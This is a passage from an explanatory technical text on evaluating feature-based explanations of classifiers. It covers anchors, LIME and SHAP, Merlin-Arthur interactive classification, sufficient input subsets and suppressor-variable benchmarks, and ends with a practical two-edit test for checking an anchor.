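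Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used programs that search for *counterfactual examples*, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction. They measured a feature's necessity by letting the programs change only that feature and counting how often they found a counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed, let everything else change, and recorded how far the success rate fell.

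For 200 German credit cases with 20 features each, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. The program could reverse almost every prediction by changing the features outside the top three. On the German credit and census data, holding a top feature fixed did little to stop the program from reversing predictions, so sufficiency was near 0. Even the loan grade in the Lending Club data, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases, had a sufficiency below 20% with one of the two programs.

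These results are a fair warning against reading a high rank as "this feature decided the case". But the necessity test compares one feature with a group of 17, so the group was bound to do better. The sufficiency test is also closer to the logic solver's search for an exception than to precision. A feature can keep the prediction in 95% of ordinary cases and still score 0 if the program reliably finds a case from the other 5%. Mothilal and colleagues did not test anchors, whose rules usually combine several features.

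*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) defines an explanation relative to a single image rather than a set of possible inputs, and says that anchors give less intuitive results on images. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows another weakness of sufficiency. In one of its examples, a sufficient set of pixels gave a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest score if there are hundreds of possible labels. A larger set that also had to account for the model's confidence reached 0.757, more than the original image, but precision does not measure this difference. A common image classifier needed 82% of the picture to meet the strictest form of the confidence requirement.

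An explanation can pass probabilistic versions of both tests and still be poor. Chockler and Halpern imagine a classifier that looks for brain tumours, which are rare, and a scan that it labels "no tumour". The scan contains a dark pixel that, with a different value, helps to explain the label "tumour" in another scan. The pixel's present value seems sufficient for "no tumour", because almost every scan with that value gets this label. It also seems necessary, because changing it together with the other pixels that make up that tumour usually changes the label. But the explanation is poor because a single dark pixel gives no reason to believe that the brain is healthy.

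The proposed remedy is to change the distribution. If the scans come from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and both probabilities have to be very close to 1, the explanation must include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. If tumours have a known minimum size, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that size would be enough.

### When the choice of feature reveals the class

Work on classifiers that explain themselves offers a different second test. One program, the selector, picks a few features of the input, and a second program classifies the input from those features alone. If the second program is accurate, it seems the features must be informative.

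Wäldchen and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both, so neither feature helps to identify the class. If the selector always shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands, the second program can still learn this code and classify every picture correctly. The information comes from the selector's choice of feature, not from the feature itself. In the extreme case, a selector could show the top left pixel for one class and the bottom right pixel for the other, whatever their colours. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) also warn that an explanation method can learn to encode the prediction in the explanation.

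An ordinary anchor search doesn't have this problem, because it tests each rule on a model that never learned a code from the selector. The sea would also have low precision, since only half of the pictures that contain it show boats. But for photographs, measuring precision on realistic inputs requires a generator, which may restore the water around a ship. Wäldchen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't rely on a model of the data.

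### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The method's structure comes from a type of proof in complexity theory. A classifier called Arthur receives a feature and outputs a class or "Don't know!". Two selectors pick features from the same input, Merlin to make Arthur output the true class and Morgana to make him output a wrong one. Arthur receives the feature without any indication of which selector picked it.

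This makes the sea-and-sky code useless. If Arthur takes the sky to mean "island", Morgana can send him the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid such errors, Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to find features that occur in only one class, such as part of a hull.

Two error rates on ordinary test data measure how well this works. The completeness error ε<sub>c</sub> is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the true class from Merlin's feature. The soundness error ε<sub>s</sub> is the share for which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. In each case, the guarantee uses the worse of the two classes. The average precision of Merlin's features is then at least

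$$1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}$$

*B* is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, so it is 1 if they are balanced. α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features he uses. She doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee weakens if she is much worse than Merlin at finding these features. κ measures the data's *asymmetric feature correlation*.

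Precision here is the probability that another input containing the same feature has the same true class, not the same model prediction. In the ship collection, "ship" has a precision of 1.00 for the true class and 0.96 for the model's prediction.

With both errors at 0.05 and balanced classes, the guaranteed precision is 0.90 if κ/α is 1. It falls to 0.71 if κ/α is 6, and to below 0.50, no better than chance, once κ/α reaches about 16. The guarantee also covers only the average precision of Merlin's features. An average of 0.90 ensures that at least half of the features he sends have a precision of 0.80 or more, but not that any of them reach an anchor's usual threshold of 0.95.

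### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with an invented set of 14 pictures. One class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and a seventh with six kinds of fruit. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, and a seventh with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit therefore appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 0.5.

Merlin and Arthur can still cooperate almost perfectly. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, which contain nothing Merlin could use and are also the only ones in which Morgana can find something to mislead Arthur. Both errors are therefore just 1/7, although the features carry no information about the class.

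The trick works because the fish are spread over many pictures in one class and all in a single picture in the other. The ratio κ measures this difference using only the pictures that contain a fish. Any particular fish appears in one out of six of these pictures in the first class and in the only one in the second, so κ is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. With α = 1, the formula then guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5.

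Nobody can yet check whether a real collection has a small κ. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of features in an input. But for 784-pixel digit images with one fixed-size patch as the feature, that bound allows a κ of several hundred, which would make the guarantee vacuous. They assume that κ/α is small in practice, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a set of features like the fish even if one existed.

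Giving the adversary the rest of the input doesn't solve the problem. In this version, one classifier receives the selected features, an adversarial classifier receives everything else, and the selector is trained to make the first accurate while keeping the second at chance. This is close to the combined test for sufficiency and necessity, and it stops the selector from using sea and sky, because the adversary would then receive the informative features. But the selector can still succeed with the fish and fruit in 12 of the 14 pictures. Wäldchen and colleagues also give an example with four short film reviews, in which the selector uses the word "The" to signal that "good" or "bad" means its opposite. The first classifier is always right and the adversary does no better than chance, yet every selected passage occurs once in each class.

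### Digits and a hidden preference for men

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the guarantee on handwritten digits, pairing 2 with 4 and 6 with 9. They could measure precision by counting because small groups of pixels recur in many of these images. One feature that Merlin chose for a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one chosen for a 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them 2s.

The measured precision was always above the guaranteed precision. The two were close when Merlin could show many pixels and far apart when he could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the digits. This supports the assumption about κ/α only weakly, because a guarantee far below the measured value is unlikely to fail, and because the more pixels a feature has, the fewer images share it, until only the original does and the measured precision is automatically 1.

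Their second experiment used the census data to test whether a biased system could hide its bias. They trained the classifier to accept only men and let Merlin show one feature per person, with a penalty for showing "sex". To make the bias harder to hide, they removed marital status and family relationship, which are strongly correlated with sex.

When Arthur did not have to resist Morgana, Merlin easily hid the bias by showing "education" for men and "working hours" for women, a code that Arthur learned. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the same penalty. With a penalty almost three times as large, he did hide it, but Arthur's accuracy dropped to 0.45, about chance, so the discrimination stopped. The researchers suggest that an auditor could check a company's hiring system this way with their own Morgana, provided that it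 is as powerful as the company's Merlin.

Wäldchen and colleagues removed the marital status and relationship columns from the data. With those columns included, Merlin can use them to tell Arthur a person's sex. The game can't prevent this because "husband" really does indicate a man, so Morgana can't use it to mislead Arthur. Wäldchen and colleagues concede that features may be highly informative about the class because of spurious correlations in the data, and need not point to a causal mechanism.

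The same would happen with the invented ships. Every picture with water is a picture of a ship, so "water" has a precision of 1.00 for the true class "boat", and Morgana can't find water in a picture of anything else. Merlin could send Arthur either the ship or the water, and both would pass. Since Arthur sees nothing else, we would know which of them he used. But Arthur is a classifier trained for the game, so this wouldn't tell us what an existing classifier does with the same photograph.

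## Correlated pixels or causes: what the experiments show

Experiments can help with two of the disagreements between the five views. The first is about image classifiers that keep their prediction when nearly the whole picture is missing. People who favour independent replacement take this as a fact about the model, while people who favour the data distribution suspect that the missing pixels distort its output. The second is whether explanation methods find the cause of a prediction when researchers already know it.

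### Twenty-five pixels out of a thousand

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest sets of pixels that keep a classifier confident, which they call *sufficient input subsets*. To test a set, they replaced every other pixel with the average colour of the dataset and checked whether the classifier still gave its class a high enough probability, such as 0.99. Unlike an anchor, a set has to pass on only one altered copy of the image, which is mostly grey.

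The search works backwards from the full picture:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and see how far the confidence falls.
2. Permanently mask the pixel that matters least.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Put the pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

Carter and colleagues used this search on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. Each picture has 1,024 pixels, so searching one takes about 525,000 queries. They tested three common kinds of neural network, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. For pictures that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, the average subset contained between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25. The networks were still at least 99% confident when given only these scattered pixels.

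People struggled to classify such pictures. Four participants each classified 100 of them, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then with 30% and 50%. They were right 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see the full pictures and 10% for guessing. The comparison favours the networks, because the search selected pixels that suited them. Still, a person who recognises a ship from its shape isn't using the same evidence as the networks.

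Some of the 99% confidence is exaggerated. Carter and colleagues rescaled the networks' confidence to match how often they are right. VGG16 then had 99% confidence on only 23 of the 10,000 full test pictures, down from 9,048, and its average subset grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the pixels. ResNet18's average subset grew less, from 2.5% to 3.5%. The subsets were still too small for people to recognise anything in them.

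Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. The zebra anchor that leaves out the head is a milder case, because its patches do come from a zebra.

### Training new networks on the dots

A network that has never seen a mostly grey picture might respond strangely to one. To show that the subsets aren't just a product of the masking, Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of each picture's pixels that the search removed last, and trained new networks on these alone. If these pixels were meaningless, the new networks should have learned nothing that helped them classify other pictures. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly.

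| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full pictures | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The second row is unsurprising, because the search chose those pixels to preserve the network's own prediction. The main evidence is in the fourth row, where networks trained only on selected pixels were almost as accurate as those trained on full pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets are real statistical patterns in the collection.

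The objection is that the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class, as it did when a selector showed the sea for boats and the sky for islands. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and only ten of them are needed to encode ten classes. As one precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class that the first network predicted, not the true class, so the selection can't reveal the right answer when the network is wrong. But the network is right more than nine times out of ten, so a code for its prediction would be nearly as informative as a code for the true class.

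Their own results give strong support to this objection. They also trained each kind of network on pixels that a different kind had selected:

| Network that selected the pixels | ResNet20 trained on them | ResNet18 trained on them | VGG16 trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The accuracy of a network trained on selected pixels depends almost entirely on which network selected them. A ResNet20 trained on full pictures classifies 92.5% correctly. A ResNet20 trained on only 5% of each picture's pixels, selected by the more accurate ResNet18, classifies 94.9% correctly. The full pictures also contain those pixels, so the improvement must come from ResNet18's selection. The new network seems to be recovering ResNet18's predictions.

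Carter and colleagues instead take the same results as evidence that the patterns aren't specific to one kind of network and so are present in the data. I think the improvement in ResNet20 is hard to explain that way.

### How much signal is left

Networks trained on random pixels classified about half the pictures correctly. Random selection can't carry a code, so 51 pixels contain a good deal of ordinary information about the class, presumably because blue pixels suggest a ship or an aeroplane. It is uncertain what explains the further 40 percentage points or so that come with selection.

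One way to test this is to show a subset to a network that had no part in choosing it and no chance to learn a code. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly. Accuracy on those subsets was 25.8% for another ResNet18 trained in the same way from a different random start, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. Such networks score no better than chance, 10%, on random pixels, so the subsets do contain some evidence that other networks can use, but most of the first network's accuracy did not carry over to them.

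Carter and colleagues infer that the collection has many different patterns and that each network learns its own. That would explain the low figures, but so would a search that exploits one network's peculiarities on grey pictures. Unfamiliarity with the masking also lowers the figures, so a low score doesn't show that the signal is missing. Networks trained on full pictures got nothing from random pixels that let other networks, trained on such pixels, classify half the pictures correctly.

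Another experiment by Carter and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They trained networks with a random 20% of the pixels missing from every picture, and removed pixels in the same way during testing. The sufficient subsets became larger, and ResNet20's accuracy on pictures with added noise or blur rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. They suggest that the missing pixels disrupt misleading patterns. But as with the Connect Four agents, training had also accustomed these networks to gaps, so fewer accidental arrangements of dots may have been able to produce a confident prediction.

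Three further tests would help to separate the explanations. The simplest is to paint every selected pixel white and train a network on the positions alone. If the network is still accurate, the positions carry the code. Another is to keep the same 51 positions in every picture, which makes a code impossible. The last is to run the search for a wrong class. If the search can find 51 pixels in a picture of a bird that make the network 99% sure of "truck", such a subset is very weak evidence of why the network answered "bird".

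On present evidence, both the data and the masking contribute. The subsets accurately describe how a network responds to a mostly grey image, but they don't show that the network relies on the same pixels in the full image.

### Pizza, plates and borders

The original search is too slow for ImageNet, because a 299 × 299 pixel picture would need about four billion queries. Carter and colleagues therefore used the network's gradient to estimate how much each pixel matters in a single calculation, and masked 100 pixels at a time. On average, 9.1% of the picture was enough for Inception V3, the classifier from the zebra example, to reach 90% confidence.

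Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the picture and away from the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

The location of the pixels depends partly on the search, which is one reason for caution. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, its subsets also lay mostly near the edges, unlike those the original search had found for ResNet18. The original search had favoured the bottom edge for ResNet20, but that pattern disappeared when they broke ties between equally unimportant pixels at random. All of these subsets are sufficient, so none is wrong, but a map of their positions can't show which parts of an image a network normally relies on.

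The second is that, as with anchors, a sufficient set may not be the only one. The plate and the table may be enough for the network to predict "pizza", but so may the pizza itself. Testing whether the background is necessary requires changing it while leaving the pizza alone.

The training experiment is also less striking on ImageNet. Inception V3 classified 77.2% of full pictures correctly. New networks trained and tested on only 10% of the pixels scored 71.4% with selected pixels and 64.5% with random ones. If any of a network's top five guesses counts, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. A random tenth of such a picture is almost 9,000 pixels, as many as in a small thumbnail, so it's not very surprising that a network can learn from them.

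### A feature that helps without being related to the label

To test whether a method identifies the right features, researchers need data where they already know which features are right. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built such a benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* and tested anchors and other methods on it.

Their benchmark relies on *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical relation to the label but help a model remove noise from another feature. In their example, a marker in the body indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex alone doesn't help predict it. But a model that subtracts the normal level for each sex makes better diagnoses.

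To see what this means for an anchor, suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of patients, and the model outputs "ill" when the marker minus the normal level is at least 1.

| Patient | Marker | Normal level for their sex | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 0 | 0 | healthy |
| Ill woman | 1 | 0 | ill |
| Healthy man | 1 | 1 | healthy |
| Ill man | 2 | 1 | ill |

For the ill woman, "marker = 1" has a precision of 0.50 because it also describes healthy men. "Woman" doesn't reach 0.95 either, whether we sample from the data or replace features independently, so the anchor has to be "marker = 1 and woman". For the ill man, "marker = 2" is enough.

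The first anchor is correct about the model, which does use the patient's sex. But Wilming and colleagues would count "woman" as an error, because they accept a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. They argue that people who see a feature in an explanation will assume such a relation. A doctor might conclude that women are more likely to have the disease.

This is a reasonable worry, but it isn't the problem of the ship and the water:

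| Feature | Related to the label? | Used by the model? | Correct to name, by relation to the label | Correct to name, as a cause of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | yes | no | yes | no |
| Water | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sex, in the disease model | no | yes | no | yes |

A benchmark of this kind would give the misleading anchor "ship" full marks, because ships are closely related to the label "boat".

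### How anchors scored

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. Pixels in the upper left and lower left carried information about the class. A strong disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and the upper right. The upper right was a suppressor, because a model could use it to subtract the disturbance from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers and ran anchors with τ = 0.95 and greedy search.

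The anchors often included pixels from the upper right. Wilming and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at around 0.6. Anchors were also among the weakest methods. The best methods, which use the correlations in the training data directly, came close to 1.

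The AUROC penalizes methods that select only a few features. Suppose 16 of the 64 pixels are related to the class, and an anchor contains only four of them. All four are correct, but the other 12 related pixels tie with all the unrelated ones at zero, so the anchor's AUROC is 4/16 + ½ × 12/16 = 0.625. Averaging the anchors over many images, as Wilming and colleagues did, reduces this effect. They also used a second measure that mostly ignores omissions. The gap between anchors and the other methods was smaller on this measure, but the ranking was similar. The small number of pixels in each anchor therefore explains only part of why anchors do poorly at finding pixels related to the class.

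The benchmark can't show whether anchors include pixels that the model doesn't use. All 64 pixels contained correlated noise, and the researchers didn't penalize the classifiers for using many pixels, so the classifiers probably gave nearly every pixel at least a small weight. If so, almost any pixel in an anchor would count as a cause of the prediction.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out by formula what several methods do with one informative feature, *x*₁, and one suppressor, *x*₂. The best possible classifier gives them weights in the ratio

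$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

where *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of that noise. In one of their settings, *c* is 0.8 and the ratio is about −1.01, so the model depends on the suppressor as much as on the informative feature. LIME and SHAP both give the suppressor credit.

They didn't analyse anchors, but part of their result applies to them. If we know only *x*₂ and sample *x*₁ from the data, the model's average output is the same for every value of *x*₂, whereas if we replace *x*₁ independently of *x*₂, the average changes with *x*₂. So sampling from the data distribution makes it harder for the suppressor to qualify as an anchor by itself, but doesn't keep it out of an anchor that also contains *x*₁, as the example of the ill woman shows.

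Wilming and colleagues warn that the smallest edit that changes the prediction also alters the suppressor, *x*₂, and that people could wrongly infer that the suppressor influences the classifier's decision. I disagree that this inference is wrong, because the classifier gives *x*₂ a weight, so changing *x*₂ alone changes its output. It would be wrong to infer that *x*₂ is related to the disease.

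### Hidden shapes and watermarks

Later benchmarks use more realistic images but provide less evidence about anchors. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) hid shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces, in 40,000 images for each task. Networks had to tell a T from an L against one of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, or ordinary photographs. The researchers knew exactly which pixels belonged to the shape, and compared 16 explanation methods across three kinds of model, each of which was at least 80% accurate.

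The correlated background made most explanations worse. When the shapes could move and turn, nearly all the methods did worse on this background than a simple filter that marks edges without using the model. Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes stood out unusually clearly in that task, which helps an edge filter. They took the methods from Captum and iNNvestigate, two software libraries built mainly for scoring individual features, so anchors were probably not among them.

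One of their tasks would probably be difficult for anchors. Each image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. A greedy anchor search would gain no precision by starting with either shape, as in Blanc and colleagues' example of a model that depends on a pair of features.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) continues this work with the same hidden shapes and with brain scans containing artificial lesions. *Feature salience* (2026) instead adds a feature that a model might wrongly rely on. Its networks learned to classify images in three versions of a dataset: without watermarks, with translucent watermarks that depended on the class, and with watermarks unrelated to the class.

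The watermarks' importance scores depended more on how much the watermarks stood out than on their link to the class. The link should have mattered most if the scores reflected what the networks had learned. The methods gave the watermarks much less importance when the researchers reversed the coding of brightness, so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones. As in the tests with hidden shapes, the methods behaved much like edge filters.

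This concerns methods that score features, and I expect it to apply only partly to anchors. An anchor search accepts a patch because of what the model does when other patches change, so a conspicuous patch has no advantage in itself, but the method used to fill hidden patches can give it one. Filling a patch with its average colour removes a sharp watermark but hardly changes a smooth piece of sky, so the search will find more evidence that the watermark matters. Covering the patch with another photograph would reduce this difference.

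Tables present a similar problem. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) generated data in which a known formula with two features determines the label. They then added two redundant columns, each a mixture of the original two, and two columns of noise. The redundant columns changed the SHAP scores considerably, although the formula doesn't contain them. But a network trained on all six columns may well use the redundant ones, so a score above zero for a redundant column isn't necessarily a mistake. Barr and colleagues tested only SHAP, but an anchor that named a redundant column could also be either a mistake or an accurate description of what the network uses.

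In another experiment by Barr and colleagues, the two original features were correlated and the SHAP scores appeared to shrink. When they kept the same network but gave SHAP uncorrelated reference data, the scores looked almost the same as without correlation. The change came from the reference data, not from anything the network had learned.

None of these experiments measures how often an anchor includes a correlated feature that the model does not use. The closest is the test in which "indie" had a weight of zero, but the software replaced words independently, so correlation could not affect the result. A direct experiment would build a model that uses only one of two correlated features, run the anchor search with both kinds of sampling, and count how often the unused feature appears in the anchors.

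### Testing an anchor with two edits

Someone with a single model can check an anchor without a benchmark. The check needs an anchor, a feature that might be the real cause, and a way to edit each feature separately. For the anchor "ship", it goes like this:

1. Collect pictures that satisfy the anchor and get the prediction "boat".
2. In each picture, replace only the water, for example with grass or a dry dock, and run the model.
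3. Go back to the original picture, remove only the ship, and run the model again.
4. Compare the two predictions with the original one.

There are four possible results for each picture:

| Water edited | Ship edited | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| changes | stays | The model uses the water, and the anchor has named a correlate |
| stays | changes | The model uses the ship, and the anchor is right |
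| changes | changes | The model needs both |
| stays | stays | Either feature is enough, or the model uses neither |

If neither edit changes the prediction, the next step is to make both edits at once. If the prediction then changes, either feature alone was enough to sustain it. If it stays the same, the model is probably using something else in the picture.

An edit can also change the prediction because it was clumsy, as may have happened with some of the edited seal pictures. A control edit can help check for this by using the same tool to change a region of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as a piece of sky. If the control edit changes the prediction in 5 of 30 pictures and removing the ship changes it in 6 of 30, there is very little evidence that the ship itself affects the prediction.

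The number of pictures matters too. If removing the ship changes none of 30 predictions, the true share of predictions that would change could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With no changes in 300 pictures, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

Testing a single case can mislead even if the edit is perfect. In the disease example, changing only the ill man's sex leaves the prediction at "ill", because a marker of 2 is high for either sex. Anyone who tested only him would conclude that the model ignores sex, but the same edit for the ill woman changes the prediction to "healthy". The pictures or patients tested should therefore include some close cases, where the prediction could easily have been different.

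Wilming and colleagues object to this whole way of testing. They argue that correlated features don't vary separately in the real world, so changing one at a time reveals little about how a model behaves in its intended use. This is a good objection if the question is how often the rule "ship" will hold next week, but a much weaker one if the question is which feature the model uses. Where available, real photographs of ships in dry dock and of open water without ships avoid most of the difficulty because they need no editing, although they differ from the original pictures in other ways.
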